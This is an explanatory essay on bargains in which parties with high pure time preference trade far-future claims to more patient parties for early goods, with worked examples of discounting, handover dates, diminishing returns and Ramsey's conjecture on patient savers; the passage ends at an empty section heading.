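# Bargains that give impatient values early goods and patient values the far future

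## What the bargain is and why both sides could gain

A value system is a set of aims, held by a person, group or institution, that ranks possible futures. Some value systems give far more weight to the next few decades than to the next few millennia, while others weigh all times nearly equally. When an impatient party and a patient one have claims on the same goods, they can strike a bargain in which the impatient party takes more of the early goods and gives up its share of the later ones. The impatient party is the seller of a far-future claim, which is a right to resources, or to what they yield, from some distant date on. The patient party is the buyer and gives early goods in exchange.

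Suppose two charities inherit a forest that earns £1 million a year for as long as it stands, and they split the income equally. One is a relief fund that wants to help poor households in the district soon. The other is a conservation trust that wants clean rivers in the valley and cares little about when. For simplicity, the income is certain and never grows, and a pound buys the same amount of relief or clean water every year. Even so, the fund values a pound's worth of relief about 1% less for each year it is delayed, while the trust values a pound's worth of clean water only 0.1% less.

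The trust now offers the fund £100,000 this year in exchange for £200,000 of the fund's money in a hundred years. Both gain from this trade, even though the forest earns no more money. The fund values the later £200,000 at about £74,000 today, so it gains about £26,000. The trust values it at about £181,000, so it gains about £81,000.

### How weights fall with time

The two charities differ in their pure time preference, which is how much less they care about a good just because it comes later, leaving aside risk, growth and any change in the good's usefulness. A party's discount rate is the yearly rate at which the weight it gives to later goods falls.

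Here "discount rate" always means the rate of pure time preference, δ, because only δ matters for the bargain. Economists often use the term more broadly, for r in the usual formula r = δ + ηg, where g is the growth of consumption per head and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its usefulness as people get richer. *Discounting for climate change*, Greaves's survey of the field, sets out this formula and includes a table of published values. In that table, the economist Nicholas Stern's review of climate policy has δ at 0.1%, η at 1 and g at 1.3%, so r is 1.4%. Martin Weitzman, another economist, has δ at 2%, η at 2 and g at 2%, so r is 6%.

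Frank Ramsey pointed out in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) that anyone who can freely borrow and lend at some rate of interest must be equally pleased with £1 now and £1 plus interest in a year, because they can always turn one into the other. This holds for patient and impatient people alike, so a party's willingness to lend at 4% reveals little about its pure time preference.

The simplest pattern is exponential discounting, in which the rate stays constant at r and a good t years away has weight e^(-rt). Ramsey's example was a weight that halves every hundred years, or a rate of about 0.7% a year. He kept the rate constant so that generations with the same preferences would not disagree about the same plan. If people discounted the first fifty years more steeply than the rest, those living in 1928 would compare 2000 and 2050 at the low rate, while those living in 2000 would compare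 them at the high one. A constant rate gives time consistency, which means never wanting to revise an earlier plan when only the date has changed.

| Discount rate | Weight after 10 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.000045 |
| 0.5% | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.0067 | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.000045 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
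| 2% | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.000000002 | 1 × 10⁻⁸⁷ |

The two rates give similar weights to goods ten years away, but very different weights to goods a thousand years away. The relief fund's entire income in year 1,000, half a million pounds, is worth about £23 today to the fund and about £184,000 to the trust. But the trust is patient only by comparison. At 0.1% a year, it gives year 10,000 exactly the same small weight as the fund gives year 1,000. Only a party with a rate of zero gives all dates the same weight.

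### Why a difference in rates is enough

A seller with discount rate s will give up anything less than e^(st) units of goods t years from now in exchange for one unit today. A buyer with discount rate b will give up that unit today for anything more than e^(bt) units at the later date. In the forest case, the fund, as seller, will give up as much as £272,000 in a hundred years for £100,000 now, and the trust, as buyer, will accept as little as £111,000. Any price in between leaves both better off. The seller's limit is about 2.5 times the buyer's at a hundred years and about 8,100 times at a thousand.

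Give both charities the same rate and the two limits coincide. The only price that neither refuses leaves both exactly where they began, and any move away from it helps one at the other's expense. (Two equally patient parties might still swap dates for some other reason, for instance because one has plenty now and little later. The forest case rules that out by giving both a steady income and making every pound equally useful.)

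Lehrer and Pauzner (1999) give a general version of this result in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, which studies two players playing the same game repeatedly. If both players discount the future at the same rate, the range of payoffs they can reach is the range they could get by averaging the outcomes of a single round. The range is typically larger when their rates differ, because they can then trade payoffs across time.

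The calculation doesn't depend on what either party does with its goods, as long as neither hates what the other will do. The fund need not care about rivers, nor the trust about poverty. But if the trust planned to flood the district in year 1,000, the fund would be giving up more than its income for that year, so the limits above would no longer describe its full loss.

Ordinary credit markets already carry out exchanges of this kind. In *The theory of interest*, the economist Irving Fisher described the impatient as borrowers and spenders, "the sellers of property yielding remote income, such as bonds and stocks", and the patient as the savers who take the other side. Ramsey imagined families that live for ever, each with its own constant discount rate, and asked where borrowing and saving would finally leave them. In equilibrium, families with discount rates below the rate of interest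 reach the highest satisfaction that income can give, while the rest have only the least income on which they can live. Ramsey thought this might take centuries to happen, if it happened at all. A deliberate bargain can fix the terms at the start and, if the parties want, guarantee the seller a minimum. In its simplest form, the two-phase deal, the impatient seller gets all the goods until a set handover date and the patient buyer gets them afterwards.

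### Where the proposal comes from

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) gives the general argument for trading with rival values. Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want wild ecosystems left as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. Each side has an even chance of winning control of the future. Victory is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, so fighting on has an expected value of 50 for each side. But the ecologists care more about large animals and the diversity of species than about the number of insects. A compromise that preserves what the ecologists value most and removes much of the suffering elsewhere might be worth a guaranteed 60 to both sides.

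The argument for compromise fails for some parties. Tomasik gives the example of an agent for whom value grows with the square of the resources it holds. Half of all resources is then worth only a quarter as much as all of them, so the agent would prefer an even chance of getting everything. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. He is also puzzled that compromise is not more common, and suggests that each side may overrate its own chances.

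In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay about how groups with different moral views might share a far richer future, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill give different discount rates as one reason for trade. They list four reasons that would remain even in a technologically mature society: groups may want different natural resources, want them in different places, differ in pure time preference, or differ in their attitude to risk. Some groups might want tradeable goods soon, say to benefit people now alive, while others would not mind when they got them. Moorhouse and MacAskill give this idea only a couple of lines and don't work out the terms of a trade. They expect little gain from trade between groups that do not discount at all and for which twice the resources mean twice the value. Two such groups want the same things at the same dates, and could gain only if one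 use of resources happened to serve both well.

In the same essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether people with patient values might slowly come to own most of the future without a bargain, since people who discount less tend to save more. They doubt that this process would have time to finish if the major decisions come early, and they suggest trade as a possibly much faster route. If people with patient values could get the far future simply by saving, they would also have less reason to give up early goods for it.

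*Stratified Utopia* (Cleo Nardo, 2025) gives the fullest picture of the outcome. Nardo sorts values into "mundane" ones, which human-scale quantities can satisfy and which favour the near future, and "exotic" ones, which more resources can always satisfy further and which weigh all times equally. Resources near Earth in space and time go to mundane values, while distant galaxies and far futures go to exotic ones. In Nardo's worked example, each side gives 100 points to the resources it prefers and 1 point to the others. Each side gets 50.5 points if they split everything evenly, but 100 if each takes the kind it prefers.

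Nardo estimates about a 5% chance of this outcome by multiplying four guesses: 75% that resources go to the values that care most about them, 50% that both kinds of values have comparable influence when the division happens, 45% that they still want different things by then, and 30% that the division lasts. Nardo admits the numbers are loose, and they concern the fate of the whole cosmos, so they don't apply to a bargain over a forest or an endowment. Still, it is interesting that Nardo gives the highest figure to the logic of trade and the lowest to the chance that the division lasts. Nardo also prefers dividing by region to dividing by date.

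A reader commenting on the essay raises a problem with the condition about hostile uses. Some people see wild nature as full of suffering, while others would find a fully managed world torturous. The commenter argues that no partition will satisfy both sides if each is horrified by the other's ideal. Nardo concedes having no good answer for such cases but thinks they are rare.

### Whether anyone should discount at all

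Many philosophers would say that the relief fund is making a mistake. Ramsey called discounting later wellbeing "ethically indefensible" and blamed weak imagination. The basic argument, as Greaves reports it, is that impartiality makes curing a headache worth the same in any year. The economist Tyler Cowen gives another argument. Suppose Sarah could live in this century or the next, and would be slightly better off in the next, with everyone else unaffected. A positive discount rate can still rank the later life as the worse outcome.

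Defenders reply that common morality lets people favour those close to them, and that a zero rate would require too much sacrifice from the living. The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated, on assumptions that seemed plausible, that people would have to save over two thirds of their income under a zero rate. Critics answer that people can value all times equally without being obliged to maximise total value, and that Arrow's figure depends heavily on how quickly he assumed extra consumption becomes less useful.

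Several philosophers have recently defended pure time preference. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, argues that partiality between generations can justify it. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, appeal to practical facts about people's place in time, such as the fact that they can affect only what comes after them. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, goes furthest, arguing that nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives. But Lloyd thinks discounting is plausible only if the weight levels off above zero, which would alter the bargain. A seller whose weight never fell below 0.1 would care more about anything more than about 2,300 years away than a buyer who discounts at a steady 0.1% a year, so their roles would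 reverse for that period.

The bargain needs only that some parties have more pure time preference than others, whichever side of this dispute is right, and there is decent evidence that they do. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, surveyed over 200 experts on the discount rate that public projects should use. For pure time preference, the most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%, according to the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018). Those are recommendations for society, which may differ from the experts' own preferences.

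For evidence on the general public, Lloyd cites a 2003 survey by the psychologist Shane Frederick. The median respondent treated 324 lives saved in a hundred years as equal to 100 saved this year, which implies a discount rate of nearly 1.2% a year. Yet 64% of respondents in the study called a death from pollution next year and one in a hundred years "equally bad". Some may also have doubted that the distant lives would really be saved, which is a concern about risk rather than pure time preference.

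Even Ramsey seems to have had two discount rates. In a talk to a private Cambridge society before his 1928 paper, he said that the world's eventual cooling had a present value of "almost nothing" at compound discount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) favours the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that the talk used Ramsey's personal rate, while the paper used the rate appropriate for a whole society. An institution entering a bargain could easily have two rates as well.

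### What a designer has to settle

Someone who drafts such a bargain, or has to judge one, faces these questions in roughly this order:

1. Why does the seller want its goods early? The relief fund may be impatient, or it may merely fear that the forest will burn down.
2. Who gets which goods at which dates?
3. What is the price, and when does the buyer pay it? Between £111,000 and £272,000 there is plenty to argue over.
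4. Will the seller, or whoever speaks for it later, regret the sale?
5. What makes the bargain hold once the seller has had its early goods? Lehrer and Pauzner found that some trades across time cannot survive as an equilibrium however patient the players are, even when both would do at least as well as their fallback, meaning what each could secure for itself outside the bargain.
6. What happens if a party's discount rate changes after the bargain is made?

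## Finding out why a party wants its goods early

The relief fund might want money early because of pure time preference, because it is short of cash, or because it fears the forest will burn. Anyone designing the bargain needs to know which, since the motive affects what the fund will sell and at what point it will refuse.

A party whose only motive is pure time preference is the simplest to deal with. It will trade away goods from any date if offered enough in return, and its limit grows by the same proportion every year. Other motives can produce the same limit at one date and a very different one at another. A designer therefore observes only a party's apparent rate, which is the discount rate that would explain its choices if pure time preference were its only motive.

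### A small amount, wanted for ever

Some parties need a modest amount of something and gain nothing from more. They look impatient because they show little interest in owning large parts of the far future, yet they may want their small amount for as long as the world lasts. Nardo's "mundane" values are easy to satisfy and focused on the near future, but an appendix to *Stratified Utopia* concedes that values can have one trait without the other. "My mundane values are longtermist in some sense, even though they aren't scope-sensitive," Nardo writes, meaning that these values extend to distant times but don't call for more and more resources there. This is one reason Nardo dislikes dividing the future by date. If people with modest values received only the first million years, their grandchildren would live well, but their later descendants would lose their home and every sacred site.

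Suppose a community and a patient buyer have equal claims on a hundred planets, each habitable for a million years. The community wants to live on one planet for as long as that planet stays habitable. It cares equally about every century there and has almost no use for a second planet. The buyer wants as many planets as possible for as many years as possible.

An adviser asks the community whether it would rather have some spare planets now or more later. The community cares little either way, but a few people would enjoy visiting them, so it chooses now. From several such answers, the adviser infers an apparent discount rate of 1% a year. If the community really discounted at that rate and had a steady income, everything after year 1,000 would be only about 0.005% of the total value. The adviser therefore recommends a two-phase deal in which the community gets all hundred planets until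 year 1,000 and none afterwards.

The community signs, and gets 1,000 of the million years it wanted. If it had refused, its own fifty planets would have given it all million years, so the deal leaves it far worse off. The buyer gains very little from this harm. It gets 99.9 million planet-years under the two-phase deal, but would still get 99 million if the community kept one planet to the end and the buyer took the other 99 from the start.

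A party like this will trade away nearly everything above its small share, early goods included, but it won't trade the share itself for any quantity of early goods. It is hard to find something to offer in return, since more planets are no use to it. The other party might offer to defend the planet, or to keep it habitable for longer. A designer should also check that the party would stop wanting more once it had its share. Nardo points out that some modest-looking wants are comparative, and a group that wants to outrank its neighbours will want more whenever they get more.

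### Doubt about the later goods

Doubt about the future can look like impatience. In an example from Podgorski's *Rationality and Time Bias* (2025), someone prefers dinner at a favourite restaurant now to a voucher for the same dinner in a year, but only because the restaurant might close or their tastes might change.

Suppose the relief fund's pure time preference is only 0.1%, the same as the trust's, and the other 0.9 points of its apparent rate come from fear that the forest will burn. If the trust thinks fire equally likely, it will discount later income just as much, and the two will have no reason to trade. If the trust thinks the forest is safe, they can still agree on £100,000 now for £200,000 of the forest's income in a hundred years, but the deal is then a bet on whether the forest will burn. If it survives, the fund will have sold, for £100,000, income that it would have valued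 at £181,000 had it known the forest was safe. Insurance would suit the fund better. With its later income secure, the fund would give up at most £111,000 of it for £100,000 now, which is also the least the trust would accept. A fund that fears for its own survival needs a different remedy, such as a named successor that will take over its money and aims.

People may also doubt that the later goods will be needed. Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1991), in *Discounting Human Lives*, telephoned about 1,000 households in Maryland and asked them to choose between a programme that would save lives now and one that would save a different, usually larger, number in 25 or 100 years. The average apparent discount rate was about 8% over 25 years and 3% over 100. But 47% of the people who chose the present programme twice said society would find another way to save the future lives. Without those people,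 the averages fell to 6.5% and 2.7%, so this belief accounts for only part of the result.

In a second survey, around Washington, Cropper and colleagues raised the number of lives the later programme would save, fifty years from now, from 1,000 to 15,000. The share choosing the present programme stayed at about 44%. If these people had only been discounting, some should have switched as the number grew. If a seller gives the same answer however many later goods the buyer offers, it probably has a motive other than discounting, and the buyer will learn more by asking for its reasons than by raising the offer.

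### Need now, and no way to borrow

A poor party that expects to be richer later has reason to want money now, even if it has no pure time preference. Suppose that it expects its consumption to grow by 3% a year for thirty years and then level off, and that an extra pound is worth half as much to it each time its consumption doubles. A pound in year 30 is then worth 41p today, and so is a pound in year 1,000, because the party gets no richer in between. It will give up at most £2.46 from any date after year 30 to get £1 now.

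An adviser who saw only the party's choices over the first thirty years would measure an apparent discount rate of 3% a year, and would expect it to give up £20 in a hundred years' time for £1 now. At anything near that price, the party would be selling its far-future goods for much less than they are worth to it, to get through a few bad decades. It needs a loan it can repay when it is richer. Once it has one, it will refuse to sell far-future claims on the terms it would have accepted before.

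Hardship may also change how people think about time. *Stuck in Time* found that a sudden loss of income reduced how far into the past and future people valued things. O'Donnell and colleagues replicated the finding in 2021, although most of their other replications of scarcity research failed. A party that has just lost its income is therefore in a poor position to sell anything permanent.

### Concern for people alive today

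A relief fund might care about everyone alive today and nobody else. It would value helping those people equally at any date, so the weight it gave to later income would fall only as they died, reaching zero after about 120 years. The fund would refuse to give up much of its income from the next few decades, but it would sell the income of year 150 for almost nothing. In this case a wrong diagnosis would hurt the buyer, who would expect to pay at least 22p for each pound of that income if it thought the fund discounted at 1% a year. A fixed handover date could also hurt the fund if medicine improved and the people it cared about were still alive when the date came.

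*Social bias, not time bias* (Greene 2024) argues that when people seem to discount future generations, they usually care less about them because they seem less close. Impatience is about having to wait, and nobody waits for a benefit that arrives after their death. Greene imagines someone who can have one cookie now or two in ten hours, but who will be unconscious for those ten hours. The single cookie loses most of its appeal. If a party's concern depends on family ties, as in Mogensen's argument about partiality between generations, it will fade from one generation to the next instead of stopping when the living die.

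### Weak ties to later selves and successors

Frederick (2006), in *Valuing future life and future lives*, distinguishes discounting other people's later wellbeing from discounting one's own. Derek Parfit thought that people could reasonably care less about their later selves if few of their present hopes, plans and ideals would survive in them. Dorsey, in *Should We Delay Gratification?*, compares this with friendship. People may do more for those with whom they have stronger bonds, and many have a stronger bond with their self next year than with their self forty years from now. Dorsey believes that people should treat all parts of their lives alike, but finds it hard to say why.

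Institutions face a similar problem. The relief fund's trustees may expect their successors in the next century to spend the money on opera. If so, they would gladly sell next century's income, but they would refuse if a charter reserved it for poor households. Their concern for later income may also drop suddenly at a merger or a change of board, and a constant discount rate cannot describe such a drop.

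Bartels and Urminsky (2011), in *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, tested whether a weaker sense of connection makes people less patient. They recruited 141 students a week or two from graduating. Some read that graduation radically changes a person's core identity, and others read that it hardly does. The students then chose between a $120 gift card in a week and cards worth up to $240 in a year, knowing that one student would win a card they had chosen. Those who had read that identity changes radically wanted an average of $67 extra to wait the year, while the others wanted $51. The two groups had similar expectations about their future free time and spending money.

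Reading the passage about changes in identity might have made people less certain about the future, so the second experiment, with 118 young adults, tried to test whether that uncertainty explained the passage's effect. Some participants had to choose a shop for their gift card in advance, while others could choose one when the card became usable. The freedom to choose later made people more patient, so doubt about their future tastes did matter. But the passage had a similar effect in both groups, which would be odd if it worked only by creating doubt.

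Two more experiments asked people to judge how easily they could think of either two or ten reasons why their identity would stay stable over the next year. Ten reasons are harder to find, which makes stability seem less likely. Among 97 students, the two-reason group would wait 1.8 months longer than the ten-reason group for a laptop whose price was due to fall from $2,000 to $1,000 over a year. In the other experiment, with 71 adults, Bartels and Urminsky separated out the extra preference for immediate money and estimated the weight people gave to money a year away. It was 0.82 in the two-reason group and 0.70 in the ten-reason group, equivalent to apparent discount rates of about 20% and 36% a year.

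In the last experiment, which had no manipulation, students rated their connection to their future selves, and 57 of them made choices about gift cards three weeks later. Those who felt more connected were more patient, with a modest correlation of 0.29. An earlier paper, *Impatience as Intertemporal Egoism* (Bartels and Urminsky, 2010), also found that graduating students would pay $14.83 to get a $95 gift card a year sooner after the ten-reason question, but only $9.49 after the two-reason one.

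The 2011 experiments used small samples, made up mostly of students, and delays of no more than a year. The wider evidence is also mixed. A 2026 replication of a related study, *To Know and to Care* (Bartels and Urminsky, 2015), failed. Reminding people what else the money could do made them less willing to buy something, but their connection to their future selves did not change this effect. The replication did not test the 2011 experiments, but it is a reason for some caution about them. None of the experiments concerned an institution's successors.

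Even so, a question about listing reasons is unlikely to have changed anyone's pure time preference from 20% to 36%. More likely, the apparent rates mixed several motives and the question affected one of them. Such rates are unsuitable for a long bargain. At 20%, the relief fund would give up about £49 trillion in a hundred years to get £100,000 today.

### Questions that separate the motives

Each question below removes one reason for wanting early goods but keeps the delay. A pure discounter would still prefer early goods in every case, and would give up even a tiny permanent share if offered enough in return.

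| Question for the seller | Answer that points to another motive | What to offer |
|---|---|---|
| If late delivery were certain, would you still want the goods early? | No: it doubts that the goods will arrive | Insurance or a guarantee |
| If you had a tiny share for all time, would you sell the rest? Would you sell that share too? | Yes to the rest, but never the share: its wants are small but lasting | A permanent share |
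| If you could borrow at an ordinary rate of interest, would you still sell? | No: it is short of money now | A loan |
| If people alive today could receive the goods in 200 years, would you still mind the delay? | No: it cares about particular people | A handover when those people have died |
| If your successors had to keep your present aims, would you leave them more? | Yes: it feels little connection to them | A binding charter |

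A party's answers also depend on how the designer asks. In Frederick's *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference* (2003), 401 people answered questions about saving lives now or later. Their answers varied widely with the form of the question, and many versions showed no preference for people now alive. One question is therefore not enough, and questions about money are especially unreliable. More than 60% of the studies reviewed in *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2019) asked people to choose between sums of money at different dates. But people rarely spend money on the day they receive it, so these choices are weak evidence of when they want to enjoy what it buys. A designer would do better to ask the relief fund about households helped in a given year.

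Most parties will have several motives, so the designer should ask for a new price after each change. Suppose the relief fund's limit at a hundred years falls from £272,000 to £165,000 once an insurer covers the forest, and none of the other changes affects it. Then half of the fund's apparent discount rate came from fear of fire, and its true rate is 0.5%. The fund can still gain by trading with the trust, but not at £200,000, because it would be giving up something it values at £121,000 for £100,000.

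## Dividing the goods over time

Once a designer knows each party's true discount rate, they must decide who gets which goods in which years. A two-phase deal is the easiest to start with, because the designer only has to choose the handover date.

### The earliest and latest handover dates

Suppose the forest has two new owners, each entitled to half its income. It still earns £1 million a year for ever, but the seller now discounts at 5% a year and the buyer at 1%. Both value money linearly, meaning that twice the money does twice the good.

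At a constant discount rate, an endless stream of £1 million a year is worth £1 million divided by the rate. The whole forest is therefore worth £20 million to the seller and £100 million to the buyer. Without a deal, each keeps half, worth £10 million to the seller and £50 million to the buyer.

Now suppose the handover comes after T years. What the seller gives up is an endless stream just like the original, except that it starts T years later, so it has a weight of e^(-0.05T). The seller keeps the rest, which is 1 − e^(-0.05T) of the forest's full value. It gains if this is more than the half it had before:

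1 − e^(-0.05T) > 1/2, so T > ln 2 ÷ 0.05, or about 14 years.

The buyer gets the stream that starts in year T. To the buyer, this is worth e^(-0.01T) of the forest's full value, so it gains if

e^(-0.01T) > 1/2, so T < ln 2 ÷ 0.01, or about 69 years.

Any handover date between year 14 and year 69 leaves both sides better off, and they have to bargain over which date in that range to choose.

| Handover date | Value to the seller | Value to the buyer |
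|---|---|---|
| No deal | £10.0 million | £50.0 million |
| Year 14 | £10.1 million | £86.9 million |
| Year 30 | £15.5 million | £74.1 million |
| Year 40 | £17.3 million | £67.0 million |
| Year 50 | £18.4 million | £60.7 million |
| Year 69 | £19.4 million | £50.2 million |

The range also depends on how much of the income each side owned at the start. If the seller starts with a fraction a of the income, ln 2 becomes ln(1/(1 − a)) in both limits. If the seller owned a tenth, it would gain from any handover after about year 2, and the buyer would gain from any handover before about year 10.5. If the seller owned nine tenths, the range would run from about year 46 to year 230. The latest date is always five times the earliest, because the seller's discount rate is five times the buyer's.

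If the forest lasted forever, a buyer with a discount rate of zero would accept a handover at any date, because any wait would be a tiny part of an endless stream of benefits. If the forest lasted only 1,000 years, that buyer would refuse a handover after year 500.

With linear value, no other division is better for both sides than a single handover. Suppose the buyer has some of the income in year 20 and the seller has some in year 60. The seller would give up as much as £7.39 in year 60 for £1 in year 20, and the buyer would accept as little as £1.49 for it. They can keep trading like this until all the seller's years come before all the buyer's.

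### When extra money does less good

Linear value is a strong assumption. A relief fund with £1 million to spend in a year would help the neediest households first, so its last £100,000 would do less good than its first. After the handover, it would have no money even for the neediest. If both parties had diminishing returns like these, they would prefer a more gradual change.

Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, worked out how gradually a group should shift goods from its impatient members to its patient ones. The group has a given income to share at each date, and its members discount at different rates. They looked for divisions in which nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. They assumed that the members could commit to the whole plan at the start, so they did not address the temptation for impatient members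 to back out after receiving their early goods.

Any such division gives each party a fixed bargaining weight. At every date, an extra pound must add the same amount to the weighted total whichever party gets it. Otherwise, moving a pound from one party to the other would raise the total. The amount a pound adds depends on the party's bargaining weight, its discounting and how useful the pound would be to it. Because the seller's time weight falls by 5% a year and the buyer's by only 1%, money has to move from the seller to the buyer over time. This keeps the amounts equal by making the seller's next pound more useful and the buyer's less useful.

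Their third proposition gives the speed of this movement. If the total income stays constant, the yearly change in a party's amount is

τ × (δ̄ − δ).

Here δ is the party's own discount rate, and τ is its tolerance for having a lot in one year and little in another. This tolerance equals the usefulness of an extra pound divided by the rate at which that usefulness falls as the party gets more.

The remaining term, δ̄, is an average of the parties' discount rates that gives more weight to parties with a higher τ. It is also the interest rate at which the parties would be willing to trade with each other. A party less patient than this average gets less each year than the year before, while a more patient party gets more. These changes add up to zero because the parties share a fixed total.

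#### The logarithmic case

If value rises with the logarithm of the amount, so that each doubling of a party's money adds the same value, then τ is the amount the party currently gets.

To find the opening shares, imagine that the two owners could sell their halves of the forest's income and buy income in whatever years they liked. They would start with equal budgets. With logarithmic value, a party spends a constant fraction of its remaining budget each year, and that fraction equals its discount rate. The seller therefore spends 5% at first and the buyer 1%, so the seller gets five times as much. Since their rates differ by four points, this ratio then shrinks by about 4% a year, and in year t the seller's share of the income is

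5 / (5 + e^(0.04t)).

The seller's share starts at 83% and falls to 69% in year 20, 50% near year 40, 31% in year 60 and 8% in year 100. By year 200 the seller gets about £1,700 of the £1 million.

Gollier and Zeckhauser's formula gives the same path. At the start the seller has £833,000 a year and the average rate δ̄ is about 4.3%, which is 0.67 points below the seller's own rate. The seller's income therefore falls by about £5,600 in the first year. Around year 40, δ̄ is 3% and the seller has £500,000, so its income falls by £10,000 a year, the fastest it ever falls. (The decline in δ̄ means that the pair, taken together, becomes more patient over time, which matters for whether the seller regrets the sale.)

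The seller values this path as much as a constant 65% of the income, and the buyer values it as much as a constant 60%. Without a deal, each would have had 50%. If the seller had owned 90% of the forest at the start, the buyer's share would have overtaken the seller's near year 95 instead of year 40, but the seller's share would still have fallen towards zero.

#### How the gains shrink

The logarithmic case belongs to a family that varies in η, which measures how quickly extra money loses its usefulness. Linear value has η = 0 and logarithmic value has η = 1. With η = 2, an extra pound is worth a quarter as much to a party each time its income doubles. The table gives the forest's owners bargaining weights proportional to their discount rates, as Gollier and Zeckhauser do in their two-party example. These weights correspond to equal starting claims when η is 1 or 2, and only roughly otherwise.

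| η | Seller's share at the start | In year 100 | Seller values its path like a constant share of | Buyer values its path like a constant share of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 87% | 67% |
| 1 | 83% | 8% | 65% | 60% |
| 2 | 69% | 23% | 57% | 57% |
| 4 | 60% | 35% | 54% | 54% |

In every row, the division switches from favoring the impatient party to favoring the patient one near year 40. The faster extra money loses its usefulness, the less the seller's share changes and the less either party gains. A designer who assumes linear value will therefore overestimate what the bargain is worth, perhaps by a lot. At η = 4, both sides gain so little that the cost of drafting and policing the agreement might easily exceed the benefit.

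Two parties that share a steady income cannot trade if one of them has no tolerance for ups and downs. Gollier and Zeckhauser give the example of a patient member that wants exactly the same amount every year. That member's τ is zero, so its amount never changes, and the other member absorbs any changes in the group's total income. The community that wanted one planet for as long as it stayed habitable is rather like this member.

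#### A minimum for each side

A two-phase deal can still be the right division if each party needs a certain minimum and, at any given time, values each extra unit above it equally. Gollier and Zeckhauser describe two people for whom falling below subsistence would be catastrophic. Under any efficient division, the impatient person gets all the surplus until a certain date and lives at subsistence afterwards, while the patient person lives at subsistence until that date and then gets all the surplus.

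Suppose each owner of the forest needs £100,000 a year. They permanently set aside that amount for each owner and use a two-phase deal for the remaining £800,000 a year. The handover must still fall between year 14 and year 69, because each owner gets the £100,000 with or without a deal and would get £400,000 of the surplus without one. The seller always receives at least £100,000 a year, and the designer still has only one date to choose.

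#### More than two parties

With three owners, the middle one's share can rise and then fall. Suppose owners with discount rates of 5%, 3% and 1% start with equal claims and have logarithmic value. Over a hundred years, the least patient owner's share falls from 56% to 6%, and the most patient owner's rises from 11% to 67%. The middle owner's share starts at 33%, rises to about 40% near year 40 and falls to 27% by year 100. This owner first gives up income to the least patient owner in return for more later, and eventually gives up income to the most patient owner. Gollier and Zeckhauser find the same rise and fall in a large group with many different discount rates. Whether a party is a buyer or a seller therefore depends on who else is in the bargain, and the roles can change over time.

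### When owners can reinvest

The forest produces £1 million a year whatever its owners do, but the owners of most wealth can choose whether to consume it or reinvest it. Suppose a pound reinvested earns 3% a year. After forty years it becomes £3.32, which is worth £2.23 today to the buyer but only 45p to the seller, so the buyer would rather reinvest the pound and the seller would rather spend it.

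In a two-phase deal, a seller that controls the forest until year 30 and gets nothing afterwards has a strong incentive to cut down and sell all the trees in year 29. The deal should therefore give the seller the income from the forest but not control of the trees, or require it to hand over the forest in a stated condition.

Reinvestment can also shift ownership without any bargain. Ramsey predicted that patient families would end up rich and the rest poor, which is now known as Ramsey's conjecture. The argument is roughly that as an economy accumulates capital, each extra machine or building adds less, so the interest rate falls. Once it falls below 5%, households that discount at 5% would rather spend their capital than keep it. Households that discount at 1% keep saving until the interest rate has fallen to about 1%. By then the less patient households have spent everything they could.

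Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, confirmed the conjecture for an economy that has finished adjusting. Mitra and Sorger (2013) went further and proved, in a model with continuous time like Ramsey's, that the most patient household owns all the capital after some finite time. According to Hayashi (2020), neither a household's earnings nor its initial share of the capital affects who survives.

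The other households don't starve in these models, because they still have their wages. They would sell their future wages too, but the models forbid borrowing against them. In *Existence of a competitive equilibrium in one sector growth model*, Le Van and Vailakis (2001) drop this ban and let everyone trade all their future income at the start. The consumption of every household except the most patient then shrinks towards zero, much as the seller's share does in the logarithmic case. Le Van and Vailakis note that Bewley (1982) found that consumption reaches exactly zero at some date. Bewley had implicitly assumed that even a starving household's next pound has limited value, which makes a complete cut-off acceptable, as it is with linear value.

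Whether impatient households end up with a living or with nothing therefore depends on a rule about what they may sell. A bargain can include such a rule, for example by barring the seller from selling or borrowing against the £100,000 minimum. One compromise is to allow limited borrowing, as in *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing*, where households may borrow against some of their future wages but must repay within a set number of periods, which keeps their debts finite.

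#### Exceptions to Ramsey's conjecture

Patient households don't take over in every model. Becker, Dubey and Mitra (2014) constructed a discrete-time economy in which even the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital. Their example shows that the conjecture can fail, but not that it usually does.

Population growth is a more practical reason for doubt. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, assume that people keep joining the economy with no capital and that existing households ignore the newcomers' interests. Depending on circumstances, the economy then settles either into Ramsey's division or into one where less patient households also keep some capital. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy for capital can move it from the first to the second.

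Impatience may also change with wealth. In *Strategic Growth with Recursive Preferences* (2016), people become more patient as they consume more, and they take one another's saving into account when choosing their own. Everyone in that model keeps some capital, so a patient party can't be sure of acquiring the far future just by saving, even with enough time.

Wages may not protect impatient households forever. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that capital and labour have so far been complements, so more machines made workers more valuable, and the growth of rich people's capital did not by itself widen the income gap. They expect capital to replace labour once AI is advanced enough. They think full automation would probably leave the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated investors in control of "all the galaxies". A seller that planned to live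 on wages after the handover would then need a guaranteed income from capital.

#### When both parties fund the same thing

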